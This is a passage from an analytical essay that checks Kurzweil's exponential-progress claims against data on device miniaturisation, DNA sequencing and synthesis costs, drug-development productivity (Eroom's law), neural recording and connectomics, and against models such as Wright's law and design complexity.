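A bit is still a bit when fewer electrons carry it, so a smaller transistor can do the same job as a large one. A motor has to supply force and a battery has to supply energy, and what people need from them rarely shrinks with the device. The forces themselves also change with size:

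| Quantity | Proportional to | After shrinking every length tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| Surface area | length² | 1/100 |
| Electrostatic force, at the same field strength | length² | 1/100 |
| Weight | length³ | 1/1,000 |
| Energy in a battery | length³ | 1/1,000 |
| Magnetic force, at the same current density | length⁴ | 1/10,000 |

A small machine has a lot of surface for its weight, so its parts tend to stick together, and friction wears them out. As machines shrink, magnetic force, which drives nearly all ordinary electric motors, weakens faster than anything else in the table. Designers of tiny machines therefore use electrostatic forces and prefer parts that bend over parts that slide or rotate.

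Those methods have produced a large industry. Engineers use chipmaking techniques to make devices with moving silicon parts, such as the motion sensors in phones and airbags. But these devices have not followed Kurzweil's curve. Texas Instruments makes projector chips covered in tilting mirrors, one for each pixel. Their spacing fell from 17 µm in the mid-1990s to 5.4 µm in the smallest versions of the mid-2010s, a factor of less than two per decade. The mirrors can't become much smaller, because a mirror only a few times wider than the wavelength of light scatters the light.

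Motors show how a series of size records could mislead. In 1960 the engineer William McLellan built a motor that fitted in a cube 0.4 mm wide, winning a prize offered by the physicist Richard Feynman. In 1988 researchers at Berkeley made an electrostatic motor with a rotor about 0.1 mm across, a reduction by a factor of only 1.6 per decade. In 1999 the chemist Ben Feringa's group made a single molecule, about a nanometre in size, that rotates in one direction under light. Measured from McLellan's motor to Feringa's molecule, the reduction is a factor of 27 per decade, far above Kurzweil's. But the molecule is a different kind of object, made by chemists rather than by engineers shrinking earlier motors, and it can't replace those motors in any device that used them.

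Batteries have hardly shrunk by comparison. Lithium-ion cells stored about 200 watt-hours per litre when they went on sale in 1991, and good ones now store around 700. A battery with the same capacity is therefore about a third shorter in each dimension. Three decades at Kurzweil's rate would have reduced each dimension by a factor of 176.

Sometimes there is little reason to make a device smaller. The swallowable camera that doctors began using in 2001 to examine the gut was 26 mm long and 11 mm wide, and current models are about the same size. Patients can already swallow it, so manufacturers have used better electronics to take more and sharper pictures.

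### Medical nanorobots by 2030

The nanorobots matter to Kurzweil's forecast of AI because he favoured using them to scan the brain closely enough to copy its design. He imagined billions of them travelling through the brain's capillaries, recording every relevant detail from close by and exchanging data over a wireless network. He called 2030 a conservative date, citing the falling cost of computing and the shrinking size of electronic and mechanical devices.

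A red blood cell is about 8 µm wide. A robot that shrinks by Kurzweil's factor to reach that size in 2030 would have been 1.2 mm long in 2001, but no one then had a robot that small with a computer, sensors, a radio and a power supply.

Engineers have made some progress since. In 2025 a team from the universities of Pennsylvania and Michigan presented swimming robots with a processor, a temperature sensor and solar cells, measuring about 0.3 by 0.2 by 0.05 mm. Each robot still has more than 30,000 times the volume of a red blood cell. Kurzweil's factor implied a size of about 0.02 mm by that date. If the robots shrank at his rate from now, they would reach the size of a blood cell in the mid-2040s.

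Power is a harder problem than size. The 2025 robots run on about 75 nanowatts, which they get from light, and light doesn't reach deep into the body. A lithium-ion battery the size of a red blood cell would power one for about three seconds. A robot in the bloodstream might instead use glucose and oxygen, as cells do, but it would need a way to turn them into electricity at that scale.

Antenna size is also a problem for the wireless network. Antennas work badly when they are much smaller than the wavelength, and Wi-Fi's main band has a wavelength of 12.5 cm, about 15,000 times the width of a blood cell. An antenna that small would suit infrared wavelengths, but the water in tissue absorbs those strongly.

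Existing devices the size of a cell or smaller work without most of these parts. Researchers steer magnetic particles through the body from outside, so the particles need no motor or battery. In 2018 a team treated tumours in mice with tiny tubes of folded DNA, which opened on contact with a protein on the tumours' blood vessels and released a clotting agent. Such a device could become a useful medicine, but it makes a single chemical response and cannot record a neuron's activity or transmit it.

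## Checking the record of biotechnology

If biology is becoming an information technology, as Kurzweil says, its main measures should be improving about as fast and as steadily as those of computing. Four of them have long records: the cost of reading DNA, the cost of writing it, the number of new medicines a given research budget yields, and the number of brain cells scientists can record at once. Reading DNA has become cheaper even faster than computing has. Writing it has lagged behind, the number of brain cells recorded at once takes several years to double, and the cost of developing a new medicine rose for sixty years.

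### The cost of reading a genome

The standard series on DNA sequencing costs comes from the US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), which in 2001 began tracking costs at the sequencing centres it funds. The cost of sequencing a human-sized genome fell from about $95 million in September 2001 to about $525 in May 2022, when the series ends. That is a 181,000-fold fall, or one halving every 1.2 years. Our World in Data's *Cost per billion pairs of DNA sequencing* notes that the series isn't adjusted for inflation, but an adjustment would change the total fall by less than a factor of two.

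The average hides three very different periods:

| Period | Cost per genome | Halving time |
|---|---|---|
| September 2001 – October 2007 | $95 million to $7.1 million | 1.6 years |
| October 2007 – January 2012 | $7.1 million to $7,700 | 5 months |
| January 2012 – May 2022 | $7,700 to $525 | 2.7 years |

Sequencing improved much faster than Moore's law only in the middle period. Over the last ten years of the series, its cost fell at a slower rate than halving every two years. Farmer and Lafond's halving time of 0.8 years comes from data that stop in the early 2010s, soon after the steepest part of the fall.

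The break came with a new sequencing method. Until October 2007 the centres used Sanger sequencing, which reads DNA in stretches of 500 to 600 bases (the letters of the genetic code), each in its own thin tube. In January 2008 they switched to machines that read millions of much shorter fragments side by side on one surface. Such machines first appeared in 2005, according to *Now that NGS is more affordable, how can we make it easier?* (2025), an article by Illumina, their largest maker. The sudden drop in the curve therefore shows when NHGRI's centres changed their equipment rather than when the technology was invented.

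What the series measures changed at the same time. NHGRI doesn't add up the bills of real projects. It estimates the cost of a genome from the cost of raw data:

cost per genome = cost per million bases × 3,000 × coverage

The 3,000 is the length of a human genome in millions of bases, and coverage is the average number of times the machine reads each position. Short fragments are harder to place, so they need more coverage. NHGRI assumes 6-fold coverage for Sanger sequencing and 30-fold for the machines that replaced it (10-fold for one early type with longer reads). A genome in 2022 therefore required five times as much raw data as one in 2001, and the cost per base fell by a factor of about 900,000, five times the factor for the cost per genome.

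The figures since 2008 are also for an easier job, re-sequencing, in which software matches each fragment to an existing human genome. Assembling a genome without such a reference would need more coverage and cost more. The $95 million and $525 figures are therefore for somewhat different products, but this kind of difference could explain only a small part of a 181,000-fold fall.

NHGRI counts labour, chemicals, overheads, initial data processing and the machines themselves, whose price it spreads over three years. It leaves out:

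- quality control and the management of individual projects
- the development of better methods and software
- computing equipment
- all later analysis, including assembling the sequence, finding where it differs from the reference and working out what the differences mean

The last item is the goal for a doctor with a sick patient, but a chart of sequencing costs can't show whether it has become any cheaper.

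### From $1,000 to $100

Illumina puts the price of a genome at about $20,000 in 2010, $1,000 in 2015 and $200 in 2025. The price halved every 1.2 years in the first five years and every 4.3 years in the following ten. Illumina now says it is shifting from competing on cost per unit of data to offering the lowest cost for the whole process, from sample to result. Customers do care about that cost, but the change of measure also suits Illumina because the price of a genome is falling more slowly than before.

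The physicist Robert Carlson, who has tracked DNA prices since 2000, noticed the slowdown early. In *Time for New DNA Synthesis and Sequencing Cost Curves* (2014), he wrote that prices had stopped falling steeply and that anyone who said otherwise should look at the data. He thought the main reason was that Illumina, which produced so much of the world's sequence data that it effectively set the price, had no reason to cut it until a serious competitor threatened its market share.

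Newer competitors charge less than Illumina. Ultima Genomics started with a $100 genome and later cut the price to $80, as its commercial chief explains in The Scientist's *High-Throughput and Cost-Effective Sequencing Takes Center Stage*. In October 2026 it advertised a $60 genome, according to Simplify, a jobs site that summarises company news. Element Biosciences (2026) announced a benchtop machine that sequences a genome for $100, with deliveries from the second half of the year. Measured by the cheapest offer instead of Illumina's price, the price of a genome fell from $1,000 in 2015 to $80 in 2025, halving every 2.7 years on average. This supports Carlson's explanation, since part of the slowdown in Illumina's prices evidently came from the market and not from the technology. But even the cheapest offers have not fallen as fast as prices did from 2008 to 2012.

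The advertised prices also cover less than NHGRI's figures do. The University of Michigan's *Advanced Genomics Core Among First to Launch Ultima Genomics UG 100* describes the $100 as the cost of raw reagents, the chemicals that a run uses up. Element's machine costs $689,000, according to Sandiegomics' *Element Joins the High-Throughput Market with the VITARI Platform*, or about $230,000 a year if spread over three years. If Element's $100 also covers only reagents, the machine adds about another $100 per genome for a laboratory that sequences 2,300 genomes a year, not counting staff.

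Cheaper genomes may also be less complete. Illumina tested Ultima's machine against its own and objected that Ultima measures accuracy on a subset that leaves out 4.2% of the genome. Illumina is a rival with an interest in the result, but the definition of the subset is easy to check.

### Why writing DNA has cheapened more slowly

DNA synthesis means making DNA with a chosen sequence. Laboratories order short single strands, called oligos, or whole genes, which suppliers usually assemble from oligos. In 2000, Carlson began collecting prices for sequencing (reading) and synthesising (writing) DNA, mostly by telephoning people, because hardly anyone had published them. A reviewer of his first paper on the subject knew of no data suggesting that sequencing was improving exponentially. Kurzweil later cited the results, which became known as Carlson curves.

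| Price per base | 2003 | 2014 | Fall | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading DNA | $0.05 | $0.0000016 | 31,000-fold | 0.7 years |
| Writing a gene | $4.00 | $0.15 | 27-fold | 2.3 years |
| Writing a short oligo | $0.15 | $0.06 | 2.5-fold | 8 years |

Gene prices then fell again, to about $0.02 per base in 2017. Over the full 14 years they halved every 1.8 years, about as fast as Moore's law. Much of the drop came from better ways of assembling genes, since oligos barely became cheaper.

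Chemistry accounts for part of the gap between reading and writing DNA. The standard method, phosphoramidite synthesis, adds one base per cycle, and in each cycle a few strands fail to grow. If 99.5% of strands grow in each cycle, only 37% are complete after 200 cycles, so suppliers have to build genes of a thousand bases or more from short pieces called oligos. By 2014 labour, rent and equipment made up most of the cost of an oligo. Carlson thought prices would not fall much further unless someone automated the work or replaced the chemistry.

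Demand also affects prices. Each new generation of computers needs more transistors, so cheaper transistors sell in ever larger numbers. But a company that makes a protein in yeast needs to buy the gene only once, because the cells then copy it. Carlson estimated that prices had fallen about as fast as orders had grown, which left the industry's revenue roughly flat for ten years. Some suppliers sold below cost, and many went bankrupt. He concluded that prices were not guaranteed to keep falling and might sometimes rise.

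Recent data on DNA synthesis are poor. Carlson (2025), in *DNA Synthesis and Sequencing Costs and Productivity for 2025*, reports that suppliers can now assemble genes from oligos made in tiny quantities on chip-like arrays, at prices reportedly between $0.00001 and $0.001 per base. The last point on a price trend line could therefore fall anywhere in a hundredfold range. His series for synthesis productivity, in bases per person per day, has had no new data since 2008 because suppliers keep the performance of their machines secret.

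Cheaper genes would help less than you would expect from the price per base, because most of the cost comes after the DNA arrives, from putting the gene into an organism and testing whether it works there.

### Eroom's law

In 2012 Jack Scannell, a drug industry analyst, and three colleagues gave the name Eroom's law ("Moore" spelled backwards) to a long decline in the productivity of drug research. They divided the number of new drugs the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved each year by the industry's research spending in billions of inflation-adjusted dollars. The result halved about every nine years between 1950 and 2010, a roughly hundredfold fall. It is close to a straight line on a logarithmic chart, which means the decline was close to exponential.

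The fall happened while the industry's tools improved enormously. *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) lists some of the gains. By the end of the 1990s, new chemical methods let each chemist make perhaps 800 times as many compounds a year. DNA sequencing became over a billion times faster after the 1970s. The labour needed to work out a protein's structure fell more than a thousandfold in fifty years, and the cost of testing a library of compounds against a protein fell tenfold.

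Drug approvals fluctuated between 20 and 30 a year until about 2010 while spending rose. Counting approvals is a crude way to measure output, because a vaccine for billions of people counts the same as a medicine that barely improves on an old one, and an approval in 1960 required much less evidence than one today. But Scannell, in *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*, shows that financial returns on research have also fallen, which would be hard to explain if companies were simply getting fewer but more valuable drugs for their money.

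The 2012 paper proposed four causes: competition from good existing drugs, more cautious regulators, a habit of adding staff and money to projects, and too much faith in brute-force screening. Scannell's later essay gives most weight to the existing drugs. When a patent expires, generic copies typically sell for around a tenth of the price, and they now fill over 90% of American prescriptions, up from about a third in 1994. A new blood-pressure drug has to beat several good ones that cost almost nothing. Companies therefore turn to diseases such as advanced Alzheimer's, which remain unsolved after decades of research.

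Those are also the diseases with the worst laboratory models. An infected mouse is a good guide to whether an antibiotic will cure a person, whereas no animal reproduces Alzheimer's disease well. Scannell and Bosley measure the quality of a test by the correlation between its results and the results in patients, which is 0 for a useless test and 1 for a perfect one. A simplified version of their model shows why this matters so much. Suppose that a company tests N compounds and develops the one with the highest score, and that scores and true effects both follow a normal distribution. Then, in standard deviations above the average:

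expected effect of the chosen compound = correlation × expected best score among N

The best of 1,000 scores is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 10,000 is 3.85 above it. If the correlation between a compound's score and its effect is 0.5, testing 10,000 compounds instead of 1,000 raises the expected effect of the top-scoring compound from 1.62 to 1.93 standard deviations. If the correlation also falls to 0.4, the expected effect is 1.54, below the original 1.62. In Scannell and Bosley's full model, a change of 0.1 in the correlation can offset a tenfold or even a hundredfold change in screening power.

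This explanation fits the history well but is hard to test directly, because companies seldom know how well their models predict results in patients. It also implies that past success is partly responsible for the problem, because researchers used the best models to find good drugs, the drugs became cheap generics, and research moved on to diseases without good models.

### Drug development since 2010

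The decline in drugs per research dollar stopped around 2010 and has since partly reversed. The FDA approved 46 novel drugs in 2025, compared with an average of 38 a year since 2007. Genetics is part of the reason. When a single faulty gene causes a disease, researchers can identify the patients who share the fault and build a laboratory model that behaves like the real illness. But such diseases are usually rare, and half of the drugs approved in 2025 were for conditions that affect fewer than 200,000 Americans. The rise in approvals has come with a fall in the number of patients eligible for each new drug.

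By Deloitte's measure, the cost of developing a drug has kept rising, but much more slowly than Eroom's law predicts. *A long view of pharmaceutical R&D productivity* estimates that large companies spent an average of $1.19 billion to bring a drug from discovery to launch in 2010 and $2.67 billion in 2025, including the cost of failures. American consumer prices rose by nearly half in that time, so if Deloitte has not adjusted its figures for inflation, the real increase is about 1.5-fold. Doubling every nine years, as Eroom's law predicts, would have produced a threefold increase.

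According to Deloitte's *Navigating the GLP boom*, the cost per drug rose by 20% from 2024 to 2025, as 17 of the 20 companies spent more and the number of late-stage projects fell. The companies earned an estimated return of 7.0% on their research, but only 2.9% without the new class of diabetes and obesity drugs. *The pharmaceutical productivity gap* (2024), which covers the 200 largest firms, puts the cost at over $3.5 billion per novel drug and finds that difficulties continue despite a recent stabilisation.

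The number of drugs in development rose about fourfold between 2001 and 2025, to 23,875, but yearly approvals only roughly doubled. The number in development then fell by 3.9%, the first drop since the mid-1990s, partly because the data firm Citeline changed how it counts projects, according to Fierce Biotech's *Biopharma R&D pipeline shrinks for 1st time in 30 years* (2026).

Scannell expected AI to have only a modest effect on the industry's productivity in the near term, because it helps most with chemistry, which was not the bottleneck, and has poor data on the diseases that most need new drugs. The first industry-wide figures, from the health-data company IQVIA, are a little more encouraging, with early evidence that AI-enabled programmes at emerging companies succeed more often than others. The companies chose which programmes to run with AI, so some of the difference may come from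 easier targets or better-funded teams. Total development times have not yet improved, and Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, says that they lengthened in 2025 to match the longest of the past decade. Since a drug takes around ten years to develop, most drugs finishing development now were begun before current AI systems existed, and a large effect would not show up in approvals for some years.

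### Recording neurons

The most important measure for Kurzweil's plan to copy the brain is how many individual neurons researchers can record at once, because ordinary brain scanners cannot distinguish single neurons. In 2011, Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording collected 56 studies from the 1950s onwards and found that this number had doubled every 7.4 years. They expected recordings of about 1,000 neurons within 15 years. Musacchio (2026) finds in *Revisiting the Moore’s law of Neuroscience, 15 years later* that their prediction has largely come true, since laboratories now routinely record hundreds to thousands of neurons.

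Later estimates of the doubling time differ widely. Stevenson Lab's *Tracking Advances in Neural Recording* still gives about seven years. xcorr's *Accelerating progress in brain recording tech* (2021), a post on a neuroscience blog, quotes an updated figure of six years from Stevenson and gets 4.5 with a method that gives more weight to the large numbers from recent years. Stevenson redid that analysis and got between 4.5 and 5.6. A curve that allows growth to speed up fits better and puts the current doubling time at 3.6 years. Over 20 years, doubling every 7.4 years gives a 6.5-fold increase, while doubling every 3.6 years gives a 47-fold increase, so the choice of statistical model matters more here than any new measurement.

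All these figures are for electrodes. Researchers can record many more neurons with a microscope by making the cells glow when calcium flows into them, and xcorr estimates that the number recorded this way doubles in a little under two years. By 2021 the record was about one million neurons in a mouse (Urai, Doiron and colleagues, 2021, *Large-scale neural recordings call for new insights to link brain and behavior*). *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) still gives about one million, although doubling every two years would have produced four million by then.

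Neuron counts also overstate how much the microscopes record. Calcium signals are slow, and the instruments typically take between 1 and 30 pictures a second, so they miss many of the individual pulses by which neurons communicate. Zanichelli and colleagues correct for this by multiplying the number of neurons by the sampling rate, which they cap at 200 measurements a second. The corrected measure has grown about a hundredfold since 2008, doubling about every two and a half years. Nobody has yet recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at the level of single pulses. The best coverage is about 80% of the brain of a larval zebrafish, at a much lower speed than recording single pulses requires.

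A mouse has roughly 70 million neurons, so recording all of them would require about six more doublings of the current record. That would take 12 years at xcorr's rate for microscopes and 45 years at the rate Stevenson and Kording found. Urai and colleagues, using a similar extrapolation, estimate between two decades and more than a century. Brain tissue scatters light, and electrodes displace the tissue, so physical limits may stop the trend before it gets that far.

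### Mapping the brain's wiring

A connectome is a map of all the connections between neurons. To make one, researchers preserve a dead brain, cut it into slices a few tens of nanometres thick, photograph them with an electron microscope and trace every neuron from slice to slice. Software now does most of the tracing, and people correct its mistakes.

The first connectome, of the roundworm *C. elegans* and its 302 neurons, was completed in 1986. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that it cost $16,500 per neuron in today's money. In recent work on zebrafish larvae, the cost is about $100 per neuron. The cost has fallen 165-fold in almost 40 years, halving about every five years on average, although most of the improvement is recent.

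| Animal | State of the map in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Roundworm | about ten complete nervous systems |
| Fruit fly | complete adult brains, male and female |
| Larval zebrafish | whole brain imaged, corrections under way |
| Mouse | one cubic millimetre, about 0.2% of the brain |
| Human | about one cubic millimetre, 0.00007% of the brain |

At $100 per neuron, a map of a mouse brain would cost about $7 billion, and a map of a human brain, with its 86 billion neurons, about $8.6 trillion. The actual cost today would be higher, because mammalian neurons are larger and more complex than those of a fish larva. In the human sample, researchers have fully checked only 104 of about 16,000 cells. The images of a whole human brain would fill at least two zettabytes, or two billion terabytes. Unlike recording a living brain, mapping dead tissue can take as long as necessary, so cheaper microscopes and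 better software can keep extending the work.

A map of a nervous system is not enough to explain how it works. Scientists have had a map of the roundworm's wiring for 40 years, but their models reproduce only some of its behaviour. The map shows which neurons connect, but not how strongly or with what effect, and it omits most of the chemical signals that change how the circuit works. Urai and colleagues add that recording more neurons may bring only limited insight, because the activity of large groups of neurons often varies together.

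### How much cheaper data has helped medicine

Some research was possible only because sequencing became cheap. The UK Biobank, a long-running British health study, has the whole genomes of 500,000 people. Sequencing that many costs $100 million at $200 each, but would have cost $48 trillion at the 2001 price, more than the world's economic output that year. Doctors can also now search a sick baby's entire genome for a rare disorder, and the recent rise in approvals of treatments for rare diseases depended on knowing which genes to target.

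For a typical drug, though, sequencing was never most of the cost. Reading the genomes of 10,000 patients at the 2010 price of $20,000 each would have cost $200 million, about 7% of what Deloitte now estimates for a whole drug. At $200 each, it costs $2 million, or less than 0.1%, so another hundredfold fall in price would save less than $2 million. Kording (2011), in *Of Toasters and Molecular Ticker Tapes*, similarly expected that cheaper experiments in neuroscience would move the bottleneck from obtaining data to interpreting it.

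The expensive steps in drug development are choosing the right biological target and finding out whether a compound works in people. Genetics has improved the choice of target for diseases with a simple genetic cause, but it has done much less for common diseases, in which many genes and the patient's way of life each play a small part. Testing in people has hardly sped up, because a trial that measures survival after five years still takes at least five years.

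## Finding the cause of a trend and whether several trends share it

DNA sequencing and computer chips became many thousands of times cheaper, while the cost of developing a new medicine rose. These trends alone can't show which one another field will resemble, because that depends on what made costs fall and whether the same cause operates in that field.

Kurzweil attributes the trends in every field to one cause, which is that each generation of tools helps to build the next. Researchers who study technological change have proposed more specific causes, and several can operate at once.

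### Gains from changing size

Many costs vary with size raised to a power. Engineers call this relationship a scaling law, and it can favour large or small things. Basnet and Magee (2016), in *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory*, cite a 1974 finding that doubling the size of a blast furnace cuts its costs by about 40%. One reason is that a vessel's volume grows faster than the area of its walls.

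Farmer and Lafond cite Jeffrey Funk, who studies the economics of new technologies and explains Moore's law by geometric scaling, in which chips improve as their parts shrink. Shrinking every length by 30% roughly halves a transistor's area, so the cost per transistor also halves if the cost of processing a wafer stays the same. A new generation every two years then lowers the cost per transistor by 29% a year, and one every three years by 21%. *Measuring Moore's Law* reports that the cost of manufacturing a transistor fell by an average of 20% to 30% a year while Moore's law held, so scaling could account for nearly all of the decline.

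A scaling law helps only if what people want improves as size changes, as it did for transistors but not for motors. Scaling also has a limit, which for transistors is the size of a few atoms.

### Learning from production

In 1936 Theodore Wright, an American aircraft engineer, proposed that the cost of making an aeroplane falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number built doubles. Wright's law is usually written as:

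cost = B × (cumulative production)^(−w)

B is a constant, and w measures how fast costs fall. *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009) gives a typical w of about 0.32, which means that each doubling of production cuts the cost by 20%.

Time doesn't appear in this formula, but Wright's law still produces an exponential trend in time if production grows exponentially. The economist Devendra Sahal pointed this out in 1979. If cumulative production grows at a log rate g, the cost falls at a log rate m:

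m = w × g

Suppose w is 0.32 and production grows 35% a year, a log rate of 0.30. The cost then falls about 9% a year, close to the historical rate for solar panels. If production growth slows to 5% a year, the cost falls only 1.6% a year.

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) collected costs and output for 62 technologies. Production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case, and the measured values of w were close to m/g. This explains why Wright's law and a simple time trend fit the past about equally well. The two give different forecasts for any product whose sales stop growing, and a chart of cost against time can't show which forecast to trust.

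A close fit between production and cost doesn't prove that manufacturers learned by producing. Lower prices also raise sales, so falling costs may have caused production to grow. Larger factories can also make each unit more cheaply even if nobody in them learns anything. *Applying endogenous learning models in energy system optimization* (2021) adds that fitting a curve only to production attributes savings from research to production. Nordhaus argued that ignoring outside innovation biases estimates of w upwards, and according to *Limits to green growth and the dynamics of innovation* (2019) he considered values between 0 and 0.5 realistic.

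The Second World War provides a better test. *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) argues that armies ordered weapons because they needed them, not because the price had dropped. Output rose, peaked and fell, so experience no longer grew in step with time. Ford's output of M-20 armoured cars, for example, reached 400 a month in September 1943 and had dropped sharply by the following spring. The labour needed for each car kept falling even after output dropped, which counts against factory size as the explanation.

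Their data cover 152 monthly series on labour productivity and the unit costs of more than 500 military products. Overall, production experience and a time trend explained roughly equal shares of the fall in costs, though the shares varied widely between products. An earlier study of the Boeing plant that built the B-17 bomber had found that productivity stopped growing when the plant cut production.

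Research may explain part of even the half associated with experience. Lafond and colleagues describe a study of chemical products in which the link between costs and production was strongest where the company had also run specific research projects. A company that makes more of something saves more from a cheaper process, so it has more reason to pay for the research.

Commercial production isn't always necessary for a technology to improve either. Funk and Magee (2015), in *Rapid improvements with no commercial production*, examined 13 technologies that became much better or cheaper before anyone produced them commercially. Deliberate research produced these gains through new materials, changes to the manufacturing process and smaller features.

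### Designs whose parts can be improved separately

McNerney and colleagues asked why some technologies improve so much faster than others, and built a simple model of trial and error. A design consists of parts, each with its own cost, and a change to one part affects d parts, counting itself. Engineers repeatedly do the following:

1. They pick a part at random.
2. They draw random new costs for it and for the other parts it affects.
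3. They keep the change only if those d parts together cost less than before.

Success gets rarer as costs fall. Take a single independent part whose new cost is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The chance that a new draw is cheaper equals the current cost, so at a cost of 0.1 only one attempt in ten succeeds. If several parts have to change together, their combined cost must improve, which is much less likely. After many attempts the model gives:

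cost ∝ (number of attempts)^(−1/(γd))

Here γ measures how hard it is to improve a single part. If γ is 1, cutting the cost tenfold takes ten times as many attempts when d is 1, but a thousand times as many when d is 3. The total number of parts doesn't affect this exponent. In a design where some parts have more connections than others, the part that improves most slowly can come to account for most of the cost, and progress then comes in rare, large steps.

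Chips suit this kind of search because designers can change one part without disturbing the next. *Artifact interactions retard technological improvement* (Basnet and Magee, 2017) draws on a comparison by the engineer Daniel Whitney. Chips process information at very low power, so designers can isolate the parts electrically. In a machine that carries a lot of power, the parts have to match one another, and designers spend much of their time dealing with side effects such as heat.

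To test the theory, Basnet and Magee took the 100 most-cited patents in each of 27 technologies and counted six words or word stems that often signal conflicts between parts, such as "prevent", "undesirable" and "overcome". Technologies whose patents used fewer of these words tended to improve faster. The correlation between the improvement rate and the inverse of the word count was 0.56, which accounts for about 31% of the variation. The word count is a crude measure of a design's structure, so a stronger correlation would have been surprising. They dropped genome sequencing because the chemical formulas in its patents distorted the count.

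The model produces an exponential trend only if the number of attempts grows exponentially. If attempts grow 7% a year and both d and γ are 1, costs fall by a little under 7% a year. Chips improved several times faster, so something else must have contributed, such as gains from shrinking components.

### Growing research effort

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, treat a technology's growth rate as the number of researchers multiplied by their productivity. They found that keeping up the doubling of chip density now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The number of researchers therefore doubled about every 11 years over roughly 45 years, while each researcher's contribution to the growth rate fell to less than an eighteenth of its early-1970s level.

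This counts against Kurzweil's claim that each advance makes the next one easier to design. Recent chip engineers have had far better computers and software than their predecessors, yet the same percentage gain has required many more engineers. The tools surely helped, but the problems got harder faster than the tools got better. A trend that depends on growing effort will slow once companies can't find or afford ever more researchers.

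There is some evidence that technologies can improve exponentially without growing effort. *Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance* (Magee, Basnet and colleagues, 2014) found exponential improvement in all 28 technologies it covered, including those in which the number of patents had not grown exponentially. But patents are an indirect measure of effort, since a company can hire more researchers without patenting more.

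### Roadmaps that keep an industry on schedule

A new generation of chips needs machines, chemicals and design software from many suppliers at about the same time. A published roadmap lets suppliers plan for the same date, and a company that expects its rivals to meet that date has a strong reason to meet it too. Amaya and Magee note that Moore's law served as a planning benchmark for individual companies and for SEMATECH, a research consortium of chipmakers. This may be why progress was so steady. Companies that fell behind the trend spent more to catch up, while those that could have gone faster had less reason to.

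A target can coordinate work that is technically possible, but it can't remove technical limits. The chip industry never reached the 24 nm gate pitch in its own roadmap. In 2012 the American government set a goal to prevent and effectively treat Alzheimer's disease by 2025, but the drugs available in 2025 only modestly slowed patients' decline.

A self-fulfilling trend is also less reliable than its smooth record suggests, because it depends on companies continuing to believe in it.

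### Which causes carry over to other fields

Several of these causes also apply to communication. Smaller radio cells add capacity for much the same geometric reason as smaller transistors. Optical fibre gained mainly from using more wavelengths and putting more bits into each one. Manufacturers make network equipment in large numbers, and international standards coordinate them much as roadmaps do. But networks are hard to improve one part at a time, because new phones have to work with old masts. In Basnet and Magee's count, electrical telecommunication was among the five technologies with the most conflict words.

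In biotechnology, the causes are present for sequencing but mostly absent for drugs. Sequencing companies can pack DNA fragments more closely on a surface, so the same chemicals produce more data. Testing a drug on patients can't be miniaturised in this way. Producing more of one drug makes it cheaper to manufacture but does little to help discover the next. Issues in Science and Technology's *What Does Innovation Today Tell Us About the US Economy Tomorrow?* stresses that useful drugs depend on a better understanding of human biology. Trial and error on separate parts also works poorly in the body, because a drug that changes one process usually affects others. Research spending grew, but for sixty years each dollar produced fewer and fewer new drugs.

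AI benefits from whatever makes chips cheaper, but it is less clear how far the same causes apply to the rest of AI development. A training method has no physical dimensions to shrink. The number of copies in use is a poor measure of experience in building AI systems, because copying a finished system costs almost nothing. A company also trains only a few of its largest systems. Engineers can improve the data, the training method and the hardware somewhat separately, but training adjusts the connections inside a neural network together. Research effort is the cause that applies most easily to AI. If software does part of the research, effort can grow faster than the number of trained people.

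### How many independent curves there are

Many of the technologies with rising curves use the same chips, so ten curves are not ten independent confirmations of Kurzweil's law. A modern optical receiver turns incoming light into numbers, which a processor uses to undo the distortion from the fibre. Radios rely on processors to correct errors. Sequencing machines read DNA with image sensors or other electronics, and computers match the fragments to a reference genome. If chips become cheaper, all three technologies can improve.

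A standard formula from statistics gives a rough idea of how much evidence such a set contains:

effective number of series = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of curves and ρ is the correlation between them. Ten curves with a correlation of 0.6 count as:

10 / (1 + 9 × 0.6) = 10 / 6.4 ≈ 1.6

Adding more curves of the same kind would hardly help. At a correlation of 0.6, a hundred curves count as 1.66 independent ones, and no number of them can count as more than 1/0.6, or about 1.67. If the correlation were only 0.1, the ten curves would count as 5.3.

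The formula gives the number of independent series whose average would be as uncertain as the average of these n. It assumes that all the series vary by the same amount and that every pair has the same correlation. The second assumption matters less, because if the correlations differ, using their average across all pairs gives the same answer. For example, if ten curves form two unrelated groups of five, with a correlation of 0.6 between curves in the same group, the average correlation is 0.27 and the ten curves count as 2.9 independent ones.

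ρ should describe the two curves' yearly departures from trend, because steadily rising lines have a correlation close to 1 even if they are unrelated. The 0.6 used here is only an example, and a few decades of yearly data give a rough estimate at best. A correlation from ordinary years may also understate the risk of a shared failure, because curves that fluctuate independently while chips improve could still slow down together if chips stop improving.

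### The case that the curves are partly independent

Hard disks store data as magnetised spots, and Farmer and Lafond call their exponential improvement an "independent fact" because it depends on physics unrelated to transistor density. The erbium-doped amplifiers in optical fibre networks also depend on physics unrelated to transistor density. Better compression methods come from mathematics, though they need fast chips to run. According to *How much of the global information and communication explosion*, better technology contributed two to six times as much as additional devices to the growth in the world's information capacity between 1986 and 2007, and compression software was an important part of that improvement.

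The trends also broke at different times, which suggests they are partly independent, since one shared cause would not easily produce all the breaks. Growth in DRAM capacity slowed from 1998 and clock speeds stalled in 2004, but the cost of sequencing began its steepest fall in late 2007.

Although hard disks rely on different physics from transistors, investment in the two wasn't independent. Hardly anyone would have paid for better disks without computers to attach them to, and Farmer and Lafond acknowledge that this demand couples the two technologies tightly. Hard disks are therefore good evidence that fast exponential improvement doesn't require transistors, but weaker evidence that such improvement would have happened without a computer boom.

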